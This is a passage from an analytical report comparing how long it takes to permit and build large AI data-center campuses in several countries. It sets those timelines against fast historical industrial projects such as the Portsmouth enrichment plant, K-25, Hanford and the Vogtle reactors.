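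Cutting the permits in the illustrative schedule from six months to three would bring the first workload forward from month 30 to month 27. Cutting them to zero would save no more time, because commissioning would have to wait for the substation. Chinese developers probably benefit more from certainty than from faster permits. Prince William County's Digital Gateway project spent years getting approvals that a court then voided, and that risk is much lower for a Chinese developer with local government support.

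### The UAE's 5 GW campus

Abu Dhabi goes further than China in putting a whole project under one authority. The permitting agencies, the power supplier and the largest investors all answer to the same ruling family. The developer, Khazna, belongs to the AI company G42, whose chairman is a brother of the UAE's president. Developers still formally need separate approvals, including building permits from the municipal department and an environmental permit from the emirate's environment agency.

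Land and permits hardly delayed the start. The UAE and US presidents unveiled the planned 5 GW campus on May 15, 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). It was to start with a 1 GW cluster now called Stargate UAE. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* dates land clearing for the first two buildings to June 9, less than four weeks after the unveiling. Officials must have chosen and prepared the site before the announcement, so the real lead time was longer.

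Labor is also easier to find than in Texas. The National (2025) reported that more than 5,000 people were working on the site by December 2025. That is 25 for each megawatt of IT power in the first phase, compared with about 11 at Abilene's peak, although some may have been preparing land and utilities for later phases. Nearly all construction workers in the UAE are migrants, mostly from South Asia, and their right to stay depends on their employer. Contractors can therefore bring in thousands of workers without competing for local electricians. Human rights groups have documented unpaid wages and recruitment debts among migrant workers there, and independent unions are illegal. The government also bans outdoor work in the early afternoon for three months each summer because of the heat.

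Even with these advantages, the first phase has slipped.

| Date of statement | Expected opening of the first 200 MW |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2026 |
| December 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| June 2026 | Before the end of 2026 |
| October 2026 | 2026 |

The statements come from The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), the newspaper's December report, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. In mid-November 2026, Epoch AI still listed the campus as under construction. It put the opening at December 1, 18 months after land clearing, but its latest sharp image was a year old. Khazna's similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, is more than a year late.

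The US war with Iran is part of the background to the delay. Work in Abu Dhabi continued during the war, with measures to protect the crews, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. But the UAE is now changing the plan for the full 5 GW, Reuters reported in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the replacement as a network of smaller, hardened sites. The change probably matters more for later phases than for the first two buildings, which crews had partly built by November 2025.

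The UAE also needs US approval for its chip supply, because Nvidia must get export licenses. Epoch AI says reported agreements suggest a limit of about 100,000 advanced chips a year. In GB300 racks, which hold 72 chips and draw 138 kW, that many chips would use about 190 MW, nearly the same as the first phase's capacity. In the newer Vera Rubin racks, they would use about 315 MW. Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028, 31 months after clearing. Reaching a gigawatt by then would probably require a higher chip limit.

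Electricity could become a problem too. Zanon (2026) writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full 5 GW campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand. The state also has to build the power plants, which would then be harder than permitting the campus.

### Malaysia

In 2019, Singapore imposed a moratorium on new data centers because data centers were using 7% of its electricity. Developers moved across the border to the Malaysian state of Johor, where land was cheap and power was plentiful, according to Fortune (2025). *Malaysia's Data Center Boom* adds that national and local politicians simplified the permits and pushed for new infrastructure, including desalination plants.

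The site with the best-documented timeline is the Nusajaya campus of DayOne, a Singapore-based developer. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* dates land clearing to June 2023. The first 50 MW was running by the end of 2024, at most 19 months later, and the campus had 240 MW in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it reached 473 MW in October 2026, after 40 months. After the first 50 MW opened, the campus grew by an average of about 20 MW a month, roughly half the rate of the slower large US campuses.

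Johor has become more selective since the boom began. In 2024 it set up a committee to vet data center applications, mainly for their use of power and water, and the committee rejected about 30% of them in its first months. Developers there now face some of the same questions that held up projects in Singapore.

### Ireland's grid restrictions

European countries have much less experience with large AI campuses. In Ireland, a lack of grid connections can stop construction even without a ban on building. Data centers used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024. In 2021, the energy regulator told grid operators to judge each application by the data center's location and whether it could generate its own power or cut its demand. EirGrid, the national operator, then in effect stopped offering new connections around Dublin and expected this to last until about 2028.

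In December 2025 the regulator replaced this approach with clearer conditions. A new large data center has to provide generators or batteries, on-site or nearby, that can match its demand. After a transition period, it also has to meet 80% of its yearly demand with additional renewable electricity from Ireland, similar to the share China requires in its data center hubs. A gigawatt campus would use power equal to about a sixth of Ireland's record peak demand of 6 GW, and its developer would have to provide the equivalent of two or three large power stations. Developers can apply again under the new rules, but a campus of that size is unlikely to be quick to build in Ireland.

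Lawsuits have also stopped projects in Ireland. Apple announced a data center at Athenry, in the west of the country, in February 2015 and received planning permission in August 2016. Objectors challenged the permission in court. A judge ruled for Apple in October 2017, but the objectors kept appealing, and Apple gave up in May 2018, 39 months after the announcement, without having started construction. Apple had announced a similar data center in Denmark on the same day as Athenry and finished it in 2020.

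### The UK's growth zones and planning cases

In January 2025 the British government announced AI Growth Zones, areas where it would help data centers get planning permission and a grid connection. Sites were supposed to be able to reach at least 500 MW by 2030. A year later the government had named five zones, in Oxfordshire, northeast England, north and south Wales, and Scotland. Developers of large data centers can now ask for a national decision by ministers instead of applying to the local council. This helps if a council is hostile, but the national process requires long consultations before the application, so a project with local support may be better off applying to the council.

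Neither route protects a developer from legal challenge. In July 2025, ministers approved a 90 MW data center at Iver, west of London, that the local council had refused. Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, sued because nobody had carried out a full environmental impact assessment. In January 2026 the government conceded that its decision was flawed. Skipping the assessment had saved time at first, but six months after the approval the developer still had no secure permission. As with the Digital Gateway in Virginia, the project was vulnerable because officials had made a procedural mistake.

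Google's data center at Waltham Cross, north of London, shows that much of a British project's timeline can pass before construction starts. Epoch AI's *Google Waltham Cross* dates land clearing to January 2024 and the opening of the site's 88 MW to September 2025, 20 months later; Google (2025) announced the opening on September 16. Google bought the land in late 2020, according to Baxtel's *Google*, more than three years before clearing began. The planning application appears to date from 2018, when someone else owned the site. Google may have chosen to wait for some of the time between purchase and clearing, so permitting may not explain the whole delay.

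### The EU's plans

In April 2025, the European Commission promised simpler permits for data centers and set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years. It plans to do this mainly through the Cloud and AI Development Act. EU laws of this kind usually take more than a year to pass after the Commission proposes them, and national and local authorities would still issue the permits. Developers planning a site in late 2026 therefore have to work with the existing rules, which vary widely between member states.

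The EU also plans publicly supported "AI gigafactories", which it announced in February 2025. By that June it had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 countries, but none has been built so far. The original plan was for each to have about 100,000 advanced chips. In GB300 racks, these would draw about 190 MW, similar to the first phase in Abu Dhabi and well below the gigawatt that the name suggests.

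A small project in Norway, which is outside the EU, suggests that ordinary construction in Europe isn't unusually slow. Globaia's copy of Epoch AI's data includes a 42 MW building that the cloud company CoreWeave uses. Construction had started by January 2024, and the building appeared to be running in July 2025, about 18 months later.

### Comparing the countries

The table uses one site with known dates for each country where possible, and includes Abilene for comparison. Permit times are legal deadlines or official targets unless stated otherwise, and a dash means there is no reliable figure.

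| Country and site | Main approving body | Permit time | Months from land clearing to first operation | IT power at first opening (MW) | Latest IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Abilene | City and state agencies | Usually 3 to 12 months where rezoning is needed | 16 | 103 | 824 |
| China, Horinger | Local and provincial governments | 120 working days | 20 | 42 | 170 |
| China, Ulanqab | Local and provincial governments | 120 working days | 15 (estimated) | 38 | 221 |
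| UAE, Abu Dhabi | Agencies of the emirate | – | 18 (estimated) | 200 (planned) | None confirmed |
| Malaysia, Nusajaya | Johor state committee and local council | – | 19 or less | 50 | 473 |
| UK, Waltham Cross | Local council | 13 weeks, or 16 with an environmental assessment | 20 | 88 | 88 |
| Norway, CoreWeave | Municipality | 12 weeks for a building permit | About 18 | 42 | 42 |
| Ireland | Local council, then a national appeals body | 8 weeks, plus any appeal | – | – | – |

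The sites took surprisingly similar times to open, at 15 to 20 months. The similarity partly reflects the choice of sites, since US campuses alone range from 8 to 42 months. Most of the foreign sites also opened with only one or two buildings, which is easier than building the seven at New Carlisle.

The starting dates also mark different events. Horinger's is the date of an official ceremony, when land was also being cleared. Norway's comes from a company statement that work was already under way. In Abu Dhabi, counting from the unveiling instead of the first clearing would add almost a month. British deadlines are a poor guide to actual permitting times, because a council and an applicant can agree to extend them, and the clock starts only when the application is complete.

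Countries seem to differ more in the time before land clearing. In Abu Dhabi, clearing began less than a month after the announcement. The time before clearing was 12 to 18 months at the Wuhu computing center and more than three years after Google bought its land in England. These periods can't be ranked precisely because they start from different events and include commercial decisions as well as permits. Better construction methods wouldn't shorten them.

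There are too few sites to compare countries with confidence. Most of the 99 data centers that Epoch AI covers are in the United States, including the five largest. The foreign sites with dated records are mostly between 40 and 500 MW, so they are weak evidence of how quickly China, the UAE or Britain could bring a gigawatt into operation.

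## Large industrial projects built quickly in the past

Very few industrial sites used a gigawatt before the AI boom. The closest match to a gigawatt campus is a uranium enrichment plant that the US government built near Portsmouth, Ohio, in the 1950s. The table compares it with three American plants from the Second World War: Ford's Willow Run bomber factory in Michigan, the K-25 enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the B Reactor at Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium. K-25 and the B Reactor were part of the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs.

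| Project | Work began | First operation or product | Months | Peak construction workforce | Cost in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Run | March 1941 | September 1942 | 18 | – | – |
| K-25 | June 1943 | By March 1945 | 21 or less | – | About $9 billion |
| B Reactor | June 1943 | September 1944 | 16 | 45,000 (all of Hanford) | About $7 billion (all of Hanford) |
| Portsmouth | November 1952 | September 1954 | 22 | 22,500 | About $9 billion |

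(The costs allow for the rise in consumer prices. Construction prices have risen faster, so copies of these plants would cost more.)

All four plants started operating within two years. New Carlisle and Abilene opened 16 months after land clearing, as quickly as the B Reactor, and Colossus 2 took only eight months. The precedents don't show that the fastest campuses could open much sooner, so they are more useful as evidence of what slower projects might change.

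### The Portsmouth plant

At Portsmouth, compressors pushed a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. The process used up to 2,200 MW, nearly all of which turned into heat. Like an AI campus, the plant was mostly a few huge, plain buildings full of similar machines, with switchyards and cooling towers outside.

The Atomic Energy Commission authorized a site search for the Portsmouth plant in October 1951, according to the PORTS Virtual Museum's *Local Impact of the Plant*. It chose the land in August 1952, four weeks after President Truman signed the funding bill (PORTS Virtual Museum's *Introduction*). Crews broke ground 14 weeks later. The contractor handed over the first production unit in September 1954, and the whole plant was running by March 1956, about six months early (PORTS Virtual Museum's *Goodyear Atomic Takes Over Operations*). The plant cost $750 million at the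 time, against an estimate of $1.2 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Portsmouth Plant History*.

The government already had two plants of this kind, so the process was largely familiar. The buildings were standard industrial structures, eight firms shared the design work, and the builders used more than 100,000 prefabricated piping assemblies (Department of Energy's *Historic American Engineering Record for Selected Processing and Support Facilities*, 2022). One central concrete plant supplied every contractor. The builders installed the permanent overhead cranes early and used them to pour concrete and move heavy equipment (PORTS Virtual Museum's *Construction Begins*).

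Local utilities formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation in October 1952 to supply power to Portsmouth. The company signed a 25-year contract with the commission two weeks later and built two coal plants with a combined capacity of about 2,390 MW. Both began operating in 1955. Portsmouth's first unit was already running by then, presumably on power from the utilities' existing plants.

### K-25, Hanford and Willow Run

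K-25's builders started before engineers had finished designing the process. They didn't yet know how fast the compressors would turn, so they built a 238 MW coal-fired power house that could vary the frequency of its electricity. The first of its 14 turbines entered service in April 1944, ten and a half months after groundbreaking, according to the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*. For comparison, Meta's 200 MW south gas plant in Ohio took about 15 months to start partial operation.

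At K-25, the power was ready long before the plant. The manufacturers couldn't make enough good barriers (Gosling 2010, *The Manhattan Project*), and the first uranium gas didn't circulate until early 1945. At Prometheus, Meta's tents were ready before the power was.

Skipping steps also caused trouble at Y-12, another enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, skipped the pilot plant and demanded that the first production unit run by July 1943. Rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out its magnets that fall, and Groves shut the unit down in December. The first four units didn't run together until April 1944, four months late.

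At Hanford, the chemical company DuPont was so short of workers that it stopped building the plutonium separation plants in summer 1943 to concentrate on the B Reactor. According to the Army's construction history (Manhattan District, 1946), recruiters interviewed 262,040 people and hired 94,307, about two for every job at the peak, because so many workers left. The project also ordered steel well before crews needed it, stored it, and divided orders for similar items among several suppliers.

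The 16-month figure for the B Reactor starts from June 7, 1943, the date given in the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Hanford B Reactor*. According to Gosling, groundbreaking for the reactor's water plant was on August 27, and work on the reactor itself began in February 1944. The total is 13 months counting from the August date and less than eight counting from February.

Sources also disagree about when work on Willow Run began. Workers started clearing the land in 1941, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How Detroit Went from Motor City to the Arsenal of Democracy*, and the Ann Arbor District Library's *World's Largest Industrial Plant Drew Tens of Thousands to Willow Run* (1987) reports that the site was soybean fields 18 months before the first bomber. But The Henry Ford's museum page *Edsel Ford, P.E. Martin, and Charles Sorensen Breaking Ground* dates the groundbreaking ceremony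 to September 1940, which would be two years before the first bomber.

Whichever date is right, Ford put up the Willow Run building much faster than it got the production line working. Production began in November 1941, but the first bomber took another ten months, and people nicknamed the plant "Willit Run?" (Ann Arbor District Library). Ford's managers blamed the delay on design changes, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. The factory eventually produced a bomber every 63 minutes.

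### Wartime powers and their price

The Army could take land without the owners' consent. About 3,000 people left their homes at Oak Ridge within weeks. Another 1,500 or so around Hanford learned in early 1943 that the government had acquired their land under its war powers (National Park Service's *About Hanford*). Many Hanford owners sued over the price, and the officer in charge settled to save time.

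The public couldn't review plans for the Manhattan Project because they were secret. Gosling calls this secrecy a blessing in disguise because it let officials make decisions "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations". Congress also didn't pass the federal environmental review law until more than 25 years later.

Money and materials were unusually easy to get. DuPont worked for its costs plus one dollar, so it had no reason to delay changes to negotiate their price. When Y-12 needed more copper than the Army could find, the Treasury lent almost 15,000 tons of silver to use instead.

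Recruiters for Hanford searched the whole country, as well as Alaska and Canada, with help from the government's wartime labor agency. By September 1943 the crews were working six nine-hour days a week. Many workers lived in barracks or ten-person huts.

Building this quickly harmed some residents and workers. Families lost farms and whole towns, and the camps were racially segregated. In September 1944, an explosion killed two men at a pilot plant in Philadelphia while crews at Oak Ridge were building S-50, a much larger plant of the same kind.

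The pollution has lasted much longer than the construction did. Cleanup at Portsmouth began in 1989, and the site still employs more than 2,200 people, according to the Department of Energy's *Portsmouth Background*. Hanford's underground tanks still hold radioactive waste from plutonium production. Most of this pollution came from what the plants made and from decades of operation rather than from hurried construction.

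### The Vogtle reactors

The two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia can generate about 2,200 MW, as much as Portsmouth used. Federal regulators licensed them in February 2012, and the owners expected to start them in 2016 and 2017. They entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years late, and the cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion.

Vogtle shared several advantages with the fast projects. About 9,000 people worked there at the peak, and the builders planned to save time with prefabricated modules. The federal government guaranteed about $12 billion in loans, and Georgia let the main owner charge customers for financing costs during construction.

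But Portsmouth repeated a process that two other plants already used, while Vogtle's reactors were the first of their design in the United States. American companies had started almost no reactors in three decades, so few workers or suppliers had experience. The module factory delivered modules late and with defects, and Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt in 2017.

Builders at both K-25 and Vogtle took the risk of starting construction before engineers had finished the detailed design. K-25's builders could change a plan on the spot, but Vogtle's had to show that changes to safety equipment complied with the nuclear license.

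A data center needs no nuclear license, so Vogtle is mainly a warning about relying on new reactors for power. The late delivery of its modules is more relevant to campuses that use prefabricated equipment.

### Conditions that AI campuses share

No single explanation covers all the fast projects, but they had many conditions in common.

| Condition | Clearest examples | AI campuses today |
|---|---|---|
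| Government could take the land | K-25, Hanford | No |
| No outside review | K-25, Hanford | No |
| Priority for scarce materials | Y-12, Hanford | No, but rich owners can order early and pay more |
| Owner valued time above money | K-25, Hanford | Often |
| Recruitment far beyond the local area | Hanford | Yes, but without government recruiters |
| Construction began before the design was complete | K-25, Hanford | Often |
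| Crews repeated the same work many times | Portsmouth | Yes |
| New power plants for the site | K-25, Portsmouth | At some sites |

AI companies can copy most of the methods in the lower half of the table, and many already do. They can't take land or, with rare exceptions such as xAI's turbines, start without permits. They also can't keep a large campus secret. Epoch AI calls the common comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt" because satellites can easily spot a large data center's cooling equipment.

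Even together, these conditions don't guarantee speed. Y-12 had nearly all the wartime advantages and still ran late.

### Labor and time per megawatt

Of the four projects, only Portsmouth can be fairly compared with a campus by power use. Its builders worked 69 million hours, or about 34,500 worker-years at 2,000 hours a year. The table compares Portsmouth with Abilene, using facility power for both.

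| | Portsmouth | Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum power (MW) | 2,200 | 1,176 |
| Months to first operation | 22 | 16 |
| Months to full operation | 40 | 29 (estimated) |
| MW per month over the whole build | 55 | 41 |
| Peak workers per MW | 10 | 8 |
| Worker-years per MW | 16 | 9 (estimated) |

Abilene needed less labor per megawatt and opened sooner, but Portsmouth completed more megawatts per month because it was almost twice as large. Portsmouth needed more labor per megawatt partly because crews had to keep about 600 miles of pipe clean enough for a highly reactive gas.

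Abilene's labor estimate assumes that its average workforce was half the peak, and the older projects support that assumption. Based on its labor hours, Portsmouth averaged about 10,350 workers over 40 months, or 46% of its peak. Hanford averaged 22,000, or 49% of its peak.

Similar calculations for the wartime plants would be misleading. The B Reactor's 250 MW rating refers to the heat it produced, not the electricity it used. Willow Run's workforce of 42,000 mostly built aircraft rather than the factory.

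In *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, Reed found from wartime records that Oak Ridge used an average of about 269 MW in August 1945, or 0.9% of national generation. That is less power than two of Abilene's eight buildings need. Gosling repeats the best-known figure, one-seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States, but it is wrong. Reed suspects that the original author confused the nation's power supply with that of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional supplier.

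### The trouble with famous examples

People remember these projects because they were fast, so they aren't evidence of how often rushed projects succeed. A less famous project on the same land at Portsmouth was a new kind of enrichment plant. The government built two process buildings of 303,000 square feet each for it in the early 1980s, then canceled it in 1985 before full production. A private company later planned to have a plant fully operational at the site in 2012 but missed that date.

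Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has compiled data on more than 16,000 of them and found that only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule. Solar farms, which consist of many identical parts, did far better than nuclear plants. A campus of repeated data halls is more like a solar farm, unless it needs a new kind of power plant.

Famous build times, such as Musk's 122 days for Colossus 1, also tend to leave things out. The K-25 History Center says S-50 delivered its first product by October 31, 1944, 69 days after construction started. But it also dates the groundbreaking to July 6, 117 days before October 31, and Gosling describes the plant as still unfinished that winter.

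Optimists think large projects can still be built quickly. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, keeps a popular online list of ambitious projects that people finished quickly. Tesla's Shanghai factory is a recent peacetime example. Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and delivered the first cars built there at the end of that year. The city government wanted the factory and helped Tesla get land and permits.

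Others argue that modern rules prevent large projects from being built that quickly again. The economists Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow found that inflation-adjusted spending per mile on US interstate highways more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. Wages and material prices explained little of the increase. They thought citizens' growing power to challenge projects was a more likely cause. Bye makes a similar argument about data centers.

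For AI campuses, that argument is strongest for the time before construction. Portsmouth's builders broke ground 14 weeks after the government chose the site, while a rezoning alone now usually takes 3 to 12 months. The argument that today's labor market rules out such speed is weaker, because Hanford was also short of workers, and Abilene's builders found enough people to open their first building in six months less than Portsmouth's first unit took.
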